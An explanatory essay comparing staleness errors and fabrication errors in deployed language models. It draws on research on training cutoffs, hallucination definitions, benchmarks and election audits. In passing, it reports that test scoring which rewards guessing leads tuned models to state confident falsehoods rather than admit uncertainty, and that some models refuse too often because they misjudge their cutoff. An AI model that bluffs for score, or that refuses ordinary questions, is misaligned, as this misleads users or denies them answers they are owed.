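# Outdated answers and invented answers: do staleness errors and fabrication errors in deployed AI need different oversight?

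## The two kinds of error and the dispute about them

Staleness errors and fabrication errors are two ways an AI system can get a fact wrong. If someone asks a chatbot who runs a certain company, it may name the previous chief executive, who left two years ago (a staleness error), or someone who never held the post (a fabrication error). Both answers sound equally fluent and confident. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar example and traces the two errors to different origins. It also reports real cases from tests of Llama 2, an older open model. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the model named Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it named Bilić, who does not appear in the record of the club's coaches that the researchers used.

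A staleness error is an answer presented as current that used to be correct but no longer is when the question is asked. Examples include naming a former chief executive as the current one and giving last year's tax threshold as this year's.

A fabrication error is an answer containing a claim, source, rule or name that was never correct and has no basis in any record. Examples include naming the imaginary chief executive and citing a court case that never existed.

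The distinction matters to evaluators, who measure how often a working AI system errs; red-teamers, who attack it to find its faults; deployers, the organisations that offer it to the public; and users. If the two errors are one problem, a single procedure for checking facts is enough, but if they are separate problems, a procedure that catches one may miss the other.

### How a chatbot comes by its answers

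A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a statistical model of text. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic type, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers fit the model to trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and its numerical parameters retain traces of what that text contained. When a user asks a question and the model has no other source of information, its answer depends on those parameters. Researchers call this answering from memory, though the term is loose because the answer need not come from a stored sentence with a date and a source.

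A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that a model may lack accurate information about later events. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* also gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is fullest, which can be earlier than the training data cutoff. For Fable 5.1, both dates are in June 2026. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 has training data up to July 2025 but reliable knowledge only up to February 2025, presumably because little had yet been written online about the last few months.

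Models also stay in service. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and will not retire it before September 2027, so a business that builds on it may still be putting questions to it more than a year after its training text ends. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) expresses the resulting risk as a probability. For a fact *f*, the staleness is

τ(*f*) = P[*f* is outdated when the question comes | *f* was true at the cutoff].

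For a mathematical theorem, τ is about zero, and for the name of the president of the United States it is much larger. By the same paper's estimate, half of what was valid at the cutoff in fast-moving fields is no longer valid within six months. That figure must depend heavily on the field and on which facts are counted, but nobody disputes that knowledge goes out of date after the cutoff.

The usual remedy for outdated answers is retrieval, which means fetching documents from the web or a database when a question is asked and giving them to the model along with the question. A chatbot with web search can in principle name a chief executive who took over this morning, but only if the system runs a search, finds an up-to-date page, and bases its answer on that page rather than on what the model learned in training.

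A model can invent an answer about a fact that has never changed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. They attribute such answers to guessing: most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune their models to score well on those tests reward guessing. A birthday has no validity period, the span of time during which a fact applies, so none of the three dates was ever correct.

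### The argument for separate checks

The case for handling the two errors separately has three premises and a conclusion.

1. **They differ in cause.** A staleness error repeats something that was once true, from the training text or from an old page. A fabrication error fills a gap where the model had nothing usable.
2. **They differ in what detects them.** An existence check, which means looking up whether a cited source, case, package or person exists at all, exposes many fabrications and passes outdated answers. Those need a currency check: looking up whether a genuine fact or source still applies on the date of the question.
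3. **They differ in whom they harm and how.** Outdated answers fall on people asking about something that has lately changed, and they look right to anyone who remembers the old state of affairs. Invented answers can turn up on any obscure subject, and may embarrass whoever passes them on.
4. **Therefore they need different checks.**

A difference in cause alone would not be strong evidence that staleness and fabrication errors need different oversight, since the same smoke alarm works for both kitchen and electrical fires. The answer depends mostly on whether the two errors have to be detected in different ways. An overseer should use the harm each error causes to decide where to focus first.

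A hurried reader who checks the name of the former chief executive will find interviews, filings and the company's own press releases, all authentic and all apparently confirming the answer. A search for an imaginary person will find nothing. The argument relies on this contrast, which is real but less clean than the numbered list suggests, because some fabrications also pass an existence check. Bilić, for example, is a real football coach, so only a search for his connection with the club would have shown that the answer was baseless.

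Automatic detection raises a similar difficulty. Many detectors look for signs that a model is unsure, and Elbadry and colleagues argue that these can miss outdated answers because a model can repeat them with full confidence. But a model can also be confident about an invented answer, so until someone measures how often each happens, the two kinds of error differ at most in degree here.

### The case for a single check

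A defender of ordinary fact-checking can accept nearly all of this and still reject the conclusion. Both names are wrong today, and a customer who addresses a complaint to either supposed chief executive gets nowhere. A competent fact-checker does not need to ask where a wrong name came from, because she can rule out both by looking up who runs the company now in an up-to-date source. On this view, a currency check is simply fact-checking done properly, and the reader who "confirmed" the old name from an old press release was careless. A second procedure would cost money and add a sorting step that is often harder than the check itself, since finding out whether a wrong name used to be right requires the company's whole history, while the check requires only today's entry.

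The defender can add that outdated answers are disappearing, because web search supplies what a model's fixed training data lacks. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) accept that retrieval substantially reduces false output, especially when the answer is a single fact in an external document. The name of a chief executive is such a fact. The gap between a model's training cutoff and its release can also be short, and for Fable 5.1 it was two or three months. The defender can therefore question the need to build a system of oversight around a kind of error that engineering is already removing.

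This position is right that a check against a complete and current reference finds both errors, but it relies heavily on the words "competent" and "current". An evaluator using an answer key (a list of reference answers) written last year will mark last year's chief executive as correct and the new one as a mistake, but will still reject the imaginary name. Liu and colleagues point out that even with perfect retrieval, a model may misread a page or fail to settle a conflict between the page and its own memory. A search engine can also return an old page. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often the references that people and programs use in practice are up to date, and how often search returns the page that applies now and the model follows it.

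### Is an outdated answer a hallucination?

Researchers disagree about how to classify the two errors, partly because the meaning of their main term has changed. "Hallucination" is the common umbrella term for false model output. According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers adopted it for output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. With chatbots, which often have no source document, it came to cover fluent falsehoods about the world in general. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination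 from a model's open expression of doubt, and four said they had done so in their own work.

Most general surveys count outdated answers as hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues define "fact-conflicting" hallucination as content that contradicts established knowledge or cannot be verified by it, and they list outdated web text among the causes. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also list outdated knowledge as a cause and write that, past their training period, models produce "fabricated facts or responses that were once accurate but are now outdated". Their definition of legal hallucination covers both non-existent cases and superseded rules. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) also classes outdated knowledge as hallucination, beside factual gaps and reasoning failures, but tests it with a separate set of questions, so using one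 term for these errors does not require using one test.

Others treat time-related error as its own type of hallucination. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, calls it "temporal disorientation" and puts it at 12% of identified cases. The example given is a model's claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016. Murakami has never won it, so the claim is a fabrication by the definitions above, and the 12% cannot serve as a count of staleness errors. Cossio's conclusion that different types of hallucination need different remedies is consistent with the argument for separate checks, but the category is too mixed to give that argument much support.

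In *HalluLens*, a test suite for hallucination, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define the term differently, as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied. They treat being wrong about the world as a separate problem, which they call factuality. They imagine a model with a cutoff of September 2023 and a user who asks, after the 2024 Paris Games, about the latest Summer Olympics. The answer "Tokyo" is wrong but agrees with the training data, so it is not a hallucination. "Cape Town" is one, since Cape Town has never hosted the Games. They say explicitly that an answer that matches the training data and has become false only because the world changed should not count as a hallucination. Under the same definition, a true answer can be a hallucination. If a document says that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according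 to the document, a model that replies "Paris" has hallucinated because its answer contradicts the document.

They draw the division because the remedies differ. Declining to answer keeps a model from inventing things but adds no knowledge, whereas retrieval supplies the missing knowledge. This is close to the conclusion of the numbered argument, but their factual errors include much besides staleness. For example, a myth repeated from the training data was never true, yet they don't count repeating it as hallucination. They also list questions that require up-to-date knowledge among the situations in which models fabricate. An old cutoff can therefore produce either error, so the premise about causes should be stated more carefully than it is in its short form.

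Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They also mention a rival definition, output with no grounding in the training data, but the choice hardly matters to them because their mathematical results hold for both. They assume the training text is free of errors, so a false answer cannot be grounded in it. This assumption ignores that facts change. A sentence naming a company's chief executive may have been accurate when it was written, but if the company has since replaced that person, a model that repeats the sentence two years later gives a false answer that is grounded in its training data. Staleness errors therefore count as hallucinations under the first definition but not under the second.

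The most developed theory on the side of a single class is that of Liu and colleagues. They ask an evaluator to specify a reference world *W*, which fixes what is true for the task, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. An answer to an input *x* then hallucinates if it contains at least one claim *c* for which

T<sub>W,P</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false,

where T is the function that marks each claim true, false or unknown. Let *W* be the company's register as it stands today, and the former chief executive and the imaginary one are hallucinations alike. Now let *W* be a Wikipedia snapshot from before the handover. The former chief executive becomes a correct answer, while the imaginary one stays false. Liu and colleagues themselves say that a reference should usually be "versioned", meaning tied to a particular edition. So their definition does unite the two errors, but only for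 an evaluator who has picked the right date, and that choice makes no difference to a name that no edition ever contained.

Researchers also use the narrower term "confabulation" in conflicting ways. Kim and colleagues sort confident wrong answers by asking the same question in about ten paraphrases. If none of them brings out the right answer and the model never admits doubt, they call the error a confabulation, and they name information missing because of a training cutoff as one cause. A model whose training ended before the new chief executive arrived would fail every paraphrase whether it gave a former chief executive's name or an invented one, so both errors could count as confabulations. Elbadry and colleagues use the term for answers that match nobody in the record, to separate them from outdated ones. A published hallucination rate therefore means little until one knows how the errors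 were classified. Under the rule in *HalluLens*, for example, a chatbot could repeatedly name former chief executives without adding to its score.

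## Where an outdated answer ends and an invented one begins

An evaluator who wants to count outdated and invented answers separately needs a rule for telling them apart. Elbadry and colleagues give a precise rule for simple facts, such as who holds a post, but it is harder to apply to court rulings, medical advice and plans that fell through.

### A fact with a dated history

Elbadry and colleagues treat a fact φ as a pair: an entity, such as the United States, and a relation, such as head of government. Each fact has a history, which lists who or what filled the role (the "holder") in each period. Write *a*(φ, *t*) for the holder on record at time *t*. Let τ<sub>θ</sub> be the training cutoff of a model θ (here τ is a date, not a probability), and let *t*<sub>now</sub> be the date of the record, in their case an April 2026 copy of the public database Wikidata. Then

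Drifted(φ, θ) if and only if *a*(φ, τ<sub>θ</sub>) ≠ *a*(φ, *t*<sub>now</sub>).

A fact has drifted for a model if the right answer at the model's cutoff differs from the right answer now. This holds whether or not the model ever learned the old answer. A fact can have drifted for one model but not for another with a later cutoff.

Drift is a property of the fact, so a model can still be right about a fact that has drifted or wrong about one that hasn't. Elbadry and colleagues therefore also check which name the model gives. In their example, A coached a team until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C from 2023 onward, and the model is asked who coaches it in 2026.

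| Answer | Model with a 2022 cutoff (fact has drifted) | Model with a 2024 cutoff (fact has not drifted) |
|---|---|---|
| C, the coach now | correct, but outside the five categories | stable-correct |
| B, the coach in 2022 | obsolete-current | anachronism |
| A, the coach before B | stale-recall | anachronism |
| D, on no record | confabulation | outside the five categories |

A model with the 2022 cutoff that names B gives the answer that was correct when its training text ended. If it names A, its answer was already out of date by then. The term "anachronism" covers answers that name a former holder even though the model's training text extends past the change.

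The bottom right cell matters to anyone quoting the paper's counts. The paper applies "confabulation" only to drifted facts, so its confabulation count leaves out invented names for unchanged facts and is not an overall rate of invention. An appendix puts other wrong answers about undrifted facts in a group called "stable-confab", which the researchers use to balance their training data but do not analyse. This is the largest group for all six models they tested, making up between 46% and 76% of each model's 3,511 answers.

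Staleness and fabrication errors can be defined without a cutoff. Suppose a model gives the answer *h* to a question about time *t*<sub>q</sub>. The answer is a staleness error if *h* ≠ *a*(φ, *t*<sub>q</sub>) but *h* = *a*(φ, *t*) for some earlier *t*. It is a fabrication error if *h* does not match the history at any time and has no basis in any other record. By these definitions, A and B are staleness errors for both models, and D is a fabrication error for both.

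Leaving out the cutoff is an advantage because outsiders rarely know it exactly. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs developers publish with those the models state and with estimates from testing. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer gave January 2025 and the model gave April 2024, while testing found breaks in its knowledge at February 2023 and December 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. If a team changed coaches in mid-2024 and Sonnet 4 named the old coach, the answer would be an anachronism by the developer's date and obsolete-current by the model's, but it would be a staleness error by either date.

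The date the question is about, by contrast, is essential. Suppose someone asks in 2026 who coached the team in 2021, and the model names C, who is the coach today but was not in 2021. That answer is neither outdated nor invented, and it would pass a check against today's record. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) found that giving a present-day fact for a past date was the dominant error in conversations about earlier periods. The anachronism category can also include answers that are too recent for the question, because its rule compares the holder's term with the cutoff, not with the date in the question. If the model with the 2024 cutoff named B as the coach in 2015, that would also be an anachronism, even though B was not yet the coach.

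### Borderline cases

A model trained after a change may still name the predecessor. This answer is not outdated under the drift formula, because the correct answer is the same now as it was at the cutoff, but the user still gets the old name. Such answers are common. In tests by Elbadry and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, gave 545 anachronisms and 127 outdated answers about drifted facts, though some of the 545 concern past years. An overseer who tests only facts that changed after the cutoff will miss these errors.

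An answer may also include the date it applies to. "As of 2022, the coach is B" is true and does not present B as the current coach, so it is not a staleness error. Evaluators tend to accept such answers. *HaluEval-Wild* (2024), a benchmark of difficult user questions, instructs its grader that a reply with a phrase like "As of my last update" is very probably free of hallucination. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) restricts the word "hallucination" to statements "presented without qualifying language". But the stated date can make an answer false. "As of 2024, the coach is B" is a staleness error if C had already taken over by then. "As of my last update" is a weaker qualification because it gives no date, and a user who asks for one may get the wrong one. According to *LLMLagBench*, Claude 3 Opus gave its own cutoff as 2021, but its developer's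 figure was August 2023.

Court rulings show that "outdated" describes a claim made in answer to a particular question, not the source of the claim. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer from Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, that gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current standard for abortion restrictions. The Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. Because what *Casey* held will never change, an accurate quotation from it still correctly answers a question about the case, but the same quotation is a staleness error when the question is about current law.

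Checking the citation would not have exposed the error. The tool cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which is real and has not been overturned but describes the old test. LexisNexis's own service for flagging overturned cases showed a positive symbol beside it. A check for outdated answers therefore has to cover the rule an answer states as well as the source it cites.

Medicine adds a difficulty, because people can accept a claim for years that was never true. Suppose a medical society recommended a drug in 2015 and withdrew the advice in 2023, after a large trial found no benefit. A chatbot that says the society still recommends the drug makes a staleness error, because that was true until 2023. The claim that the drug works is strictly neither stale nor fabricated, because it was never correct but did appear in guidelines and journals. For oversight, it makes sense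 to treat it as staleness, because looking up the current guideline exposes the error, while checking that the source exists does not, since the old guideline is a genuine document.

Afroogh, Poreesmaiel and Jiao (2025), in *Beyond the Factual vs. Hallucinatory Dichotomy*, argue that sorting medical answers into factual and hallucinated ignores how medical knowledge develops. They propose three tiers:

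1. currently verifiable responses
2. tentatively examinable responses
3. predictive responses

The tiers form a gradient based on what can be verified at a given time. This helps with claims that the evidence has not yet settled, which a yes-or-no label misclassifies. It helps less with the withdrawn drug, because no tier is specifically for advice that once passed verification but no longer does. A label such as "currently verifiable" also needs its own date, or it will become outdated like the advice it describes.

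Chatbots sometimes deny that a recent event has happened. If C took over as the team's coach last month and a chatbot says that C is not the coach, the denial is a staleness error, because it was true until last month. If the chatbot adds that the news reports are a hoax, it has also invented something. A refusal to answer is neither error, but it can have a related cause. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) mentions models that refuse too often because they are wrong about their own cutoff date. The current year is also a fact that changes, and in the paper's tests two instruction-trained open models from the OLMo 2 family gave it as 2023 in response to all ten prompts.

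Plans can change before they take effect, so an outdated answer can describe an event that never happened. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an election audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that Meta's model Muse Spark gave 4 August as the date of Arizona's 2026 primary, which the state had moved to 21 July earlier that year. No primary took place on 4 August, but that was the official date until the state changed it, and the researchers attribute the error to outdated information. Similarly, "the tax will rise in January" is a correct account of the law until the rise is cancelled. A model might instead say that the tax rose in January, which was never true, but an existence check may pass that claim because an old announcement gives it some basis.

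Muse Spark also twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026 instead of 3 November. No schedule ever listed that date, but Election Day in 2025 fell on 4 November, so the model may have combined the 2025 day with the 2026 election. The answer meets the definition of a fabrication error even if every part of it came from a real page.

Some outdated answers become correct again. Arizona used to give voters five business days after a federal election to fix a signature that officials could not verify. A temporary law changed this to five calendar days for the election cycles from 2024 to 2026. A chatbot that gives the old deadline in 2026 is wrong, but if the old rule returns when the law expires, the same answer will be correct without any change to the model. The drift formula misses such reversals because it compares only two dates. If A coaches a team at the cutoff, B takes over for a year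 and A then returns, the formula shows no drift.

Finally, one answer can contain both errors. Minnesota used to require the witness to an absentee ballot to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, but since a change in 2024 any adult US citizen can be the witness. A chatbot could give the outdated requirement and add an invented deadline, saying that the witness must sign ten days before the election, which no law ever required. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue has separate codes for outdated answers and for inaccurate answers that are not outdated, so whichever code this answer gets, one of its errors is not counted.

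Labelling each claim separately avoids the problem. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-generated legal material, records several kinds of error for a single filing. Its entry for *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a Colorado case from November 2025, lists four fabricated cases, four misrepresented ones and one reliance on repealed law.

### How a gap in the record looks like an invention

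Telling an outdated answer from an invented one requires a record of past correct answers, because today's record can only show that the answer is wrong. Elbadry and colleagues built their own set of questions because earlier sets gave the right answer to each question but not the full list of holders. They limited it to four relations with good dated records (heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners) and to years in which one holder had the role throughout. These limits make the labels cleaner but exclude years with a handover.

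Even so, a missing Wikidata entry can cause an outdated answer to be labelled as an invention. Suppose the team had a caretaker coach, E, for three months in 2019, and nobody entered E in Wikidata. A model that learned E's name from a match report and gives it in 2026 makes a staleness error, but the procedure finds no match and labels the answer a confabulation. An unrecognised spelling has the same effect, as does an ambiguous match, which the matching program treats as no match. Elbadry and colleagues acknowledge that an unmatched answer does not prove that the model invented it. All these faults cause some outdated answers to be counted as inventions.

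Errors in the other direction are possible too. A model that guesses a famous coach may hit on someone who really did coach the team ten years ago, and the answer then counts as outdated although the model remembered nothing. The label describes how an answer relates to the record, and not how the model produced it. (Elbadry and colleagues study that separately, by examining the model's internal states.)

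Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, met the same difficulty with web addresses that AI systems cited as sources. They tried to open each address and, if it failed, looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a failed address as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't. On one set of research questions, between 3% and 13% of the addresses from ten systems were hallucinated by this test.

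They call these rates lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. But the archive is incomplete, and a real page that it never saved counts as hallucinated, which pushes the rates up, as they note in a footnote. This gap in the archive matters less for four OpenAI models. None of those models' dead links, roughly a hundred in all, had an archived copy, and the archive is unlikely to have missed that many real pages.

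*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) gives graders a rule that separates claims the reference contradicts from claims it merely omits. If the record names C as the current coach, it contradicts every other name, so E and D are both wrong. The list of past coaches omits E, but that does not contradict the claim that E once had the job. An evaluator with an incomplete record should therefore report answers like E as "wrong, origin unknown" and not as fabrications.

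### Is staleness only a subtype of factual error?

A critic can accept all these definitions and still object that an outdated answer is just a kind of false answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, which gives a formula for staleness, calls the resulting output "temporal hallucinations". Magesh and colleagues count the *Casey* answer as a hallucination because it is incorrect. The borderline cases strengthen the objection. Two careful evaluators who disagree about whether the withdrawn drug advice is outdated or was always false would still readily agree that a chatbot shouldn't give it today.

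The objection is right that every staleness error is a factual error, but a subtype can still need its own check or repair. For example, Rao and colleagues argue that invented web addresses call for better generation or a closer tie to the pages the system retrieved, while stale ones call for a fresher search index or a check after the answer is written. A developer who knows only that 10% of links are dead doesn't know which part of the system to fix.

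However, their own remedy partly supports the critic. They gave three models a tool that tests whether each link opens, and the share of dead links in the final answers fell below 1% for all three. This one test was enough to detect both stale and invented links. The tool also sorts dead links into those two kinds, but a user who only wants working links does not need the sorting.

It was enough because a dead link fails in the same way whether the page has disappeared or never existed. A link to a working page with an outdated rule doesn't fail, so this tool would have missed the error in the *Casey* answer, which linked to a real case in good standing. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer can find them only by reading the cited case and judging whether it still supports the claim.

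## How a model's memory produces old facts and invented ones

A model that answers from memory will keep naming a chief executive who left after its training cutoff until its developer retrains it or connects it to a search engine. But models also give outdated answers about changes well before their cutoff, partly because of the make-up of their training text.

### Why a model can lag behind its cutoff

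Suppose a company replaced its chief executive six months before a model's training cutoff. The former chief executive held the post for eight years and appears in thousands of articles in the training text, while her successor appears in a few hundred. Many of the older articles call her "the chief executive" without giving a date. A model trained on this text may still give her name the higher probability.

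Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured this kind of lag in models with public or well-described training data. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and computed each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, on every version. The month whose versions a model predicts best is its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The RedPajama models had a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 in their training data, but their effective cutoff was nearly four years earlier, in mid-2019.

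The researchers found the reason in the training data. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, because even its new releases contain many old pages and copies of old pages. The programs developers use to delete duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The only models with a sharp effective cutoff at the date of their Wikipedia copy were trained on the Pile, a dataset whose makers deliberately included that copy three times. Training on a version without the repeats moved the effective cutoff earlier.

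These models are old, and a model that best predicts the 2019 wording of an article may still name the right coach. *LLMLagBench* tests answers directly, with 1,713 questions about news events since 2021 that nobody could have answered in advance. It scores each answer from 0 to 2 and looks for dates when the average drops. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff that the paper attributes to OpenAI. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events in the next 22 months, and 0.05 on later ones. xAI's Grok-4, by contrast, stayed near 1.7 until late 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of November 2024.

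Claude Sonnet 4 also declined to answer almost half of the questions from its middle period, so caution may explain part of the drop. Because the questions are about new events, the scores measure how much recent text a model absorbed, not whether it would still favor an older answer when the text contains both that answer and a newer one.

The model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, Google DeepMind's short official description of the model, gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025.

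### How old the knowledge of current models is

The table shows the gap between stated cutoff and release date for several models from 2026, counted from the end of the cutoff month and rounded to the nearest month. The dates for the two Claude models come from Anthropic's page on Fable 5.1 and its *Claude Fable 5*. The cutoff for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and its launch and retirement dates on Amazon's cloud service come from AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. For the Google models, the other cutoff comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, and the release dates are the model card dates listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

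| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap at release | Gap at earliest retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months | 16 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 4 months | 16 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 4 months | no date given |
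| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 4 months | no date given |

These gaps are minimums, because an effective cutoff can be earlier than the stated one. In some domains, the knowledge of Gemini 3.7 Flash stops at January 2025, about 18 months before its release. Switching to a newer model doesn't always help. Anthropic lists the same cutoff, June 2026, for Fable 5.1 and its successor, Fable 5.2.

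What a gap of 14 months means depends on how often the fact changes. Elbadry and colleagues use a simple formula for the chance that a fact has changed at least once since the cutoff:

1 − exp[−ρ(*t*<sub>q</sub> − τ)],

where τ is the cutoff, *t*<sub>q</sub> is the date the question is about, and ρ is the average number of changes a year. Take a football club that changes its coach every two years on average, so that ρ = 0.5. For Fable 5.1, the chance that the club has a new coach was 8% on the day of release, and it will be 44% on the earliest retirement date. The model itself is the same on both days.

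### How a model comes to state what was never true

Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, and large models seldom get it wrong. A less famous person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, or not at all.

Kalai and colleagues explain the invented birthdays in two stages. The first concerns the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been tuned into a chatbot. They compare writing a statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. The test set for judging is half true statements and half random errors. A model that wrote only valid statements could also be used to judge statements well, so a model that judges poorly must also write some errors. They prove that the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in judging. For birthdays, no pattern separates true statements from false ones, so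 nobody can judge a birthday that the training text does not contain.

To estimate how many such gaps there are, they use a method from Alan Turing. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about a fifth of those in further text will be about people whose birthday has not appeared yet.

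Let *N* be the number of training examples and sr, the "singleton rate", the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by *N*. Let |*E*<sub>c</sub>| be the number of possible wrong answers to a question *c*. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, the base model's error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It takes the responses to which the model gives a probability above a set threshold and compares how often the model produces them with how often they appear in the training text. If the two frequencies match, δ is zero.

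Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, so the singleton rate is 0.20. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.005, and with this *N* the third is about 0.015. The error rate is therefore at least 0.18 − δ, so a calibrated base model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. The paper also proves that some calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20% here, so the bound is close to the best possible. The bound weakens quickly with less data. With a million statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum error rate falls to 8%, and with ten thousand the bound is negative, so it sets no minimum.

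The errors need not be about the people whose birthday appears once, since a model might memorise those. The singleton rate estimates how much the text leaves out altogether. Kalai and Vempala first proved a bound of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), in a setting without questions or the option of saying "I don't know". In *Innovation*'s (2026) summary of their result, a calibrated model's hallucination rate roughly equals the "missing mass", the share of probability that belongs to facts absent from the training text.

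A base model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict its training text poorly, and δ would be large. Training pushes δ toward zero, because whenever δ is not zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard these errors as a natural result of learning to predict text well, but not as inevitable in a finished product, which a developer can tune to abstain.

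Their second stage is that tuning, where the usual way of scoring tests rewards guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose that each question state a confidence target *t*, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a birthday picked at random has an expected score of about −9.

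Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a fixed database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would still become outdated. If the database says who runs a company, that answer becomes wrong when someone else takes over, even though nobody has touched the system. The central difference between the two errors is that staleness grows as the world changes around an unchanged model, while fabrication doesn't depend on the world changing. A base model would go on inventing birthdays even if the world stayed the same.

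Change in the world can still lead to more fabrication. One question in *LLMLagBench* asks who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A model with an earlier cutoff has no old answer to repeat, so any name it gives is almost certainly invented. GPT-OSS-120B declined to answer only 32% of the questions about events after September 2023, when its scores drop, and it averaged 0.19 out of 2 on those questions. As a model ages, its users ask about more events after its cutoff.

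### What changes in the model do to each error

Developers can make a model larger, train it on newer text, train it to abstain, or tell it today's date. These steps affect outdated answers and invented answers differently.

A larger model is not more up to date than a smaller one with the same training data. Cheng and colleagues compared models of different sizes in two families, one with up to 12 billion parameters and the other with up to 65 billion, and found the same effective cutoff at every size within a family. Size does seem to reduce fabrication. In *LLMLagBench*, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 1.11 on events from its earliest period, and the 4-billion-parameter version scored 0.36 on events before its cutoff. The larger model also declined 46% of the questions about events after its last drop, compared with 13% for the smaller, so it had fewer chances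 to invent an answer. But the bound from Kalai and colleagues holds for any learning method and has no term for model size, and a larger model still cannot learn a birthday that is missing from its training text.

A later cutoff corrects outdated answers about every change that the model absorbs, but new outdated answers then accumulate. The newer text must carry enough weight in training, as the three copies of Wikipedia in the Pile did. A later cutoff also helps with fabrication about recent people and events, but not about a birthday that still appears nowhere in the training text. The added text mentions many people only once, so the singleton rate may not fall. Updating a model can increase fabrication. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and others in which further training on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

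Training a model to abstain mainly affects fabrication. Some evidence suggests that developers could also adjust a model's tendency to abstain by changing a signal inside the network. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports an experiment that strengthened such a signal in ten open models. As the signal's strength setting rose from 1 to 3, the rate of committing to a wrong answer fell in all ten models, but by different amounts. It fell from 38% to 15% in Qwen 4B, but only from 43% to 41% in Gemma 4B. At a setting of 1,000, the rate was back near its starting level in most of the models.

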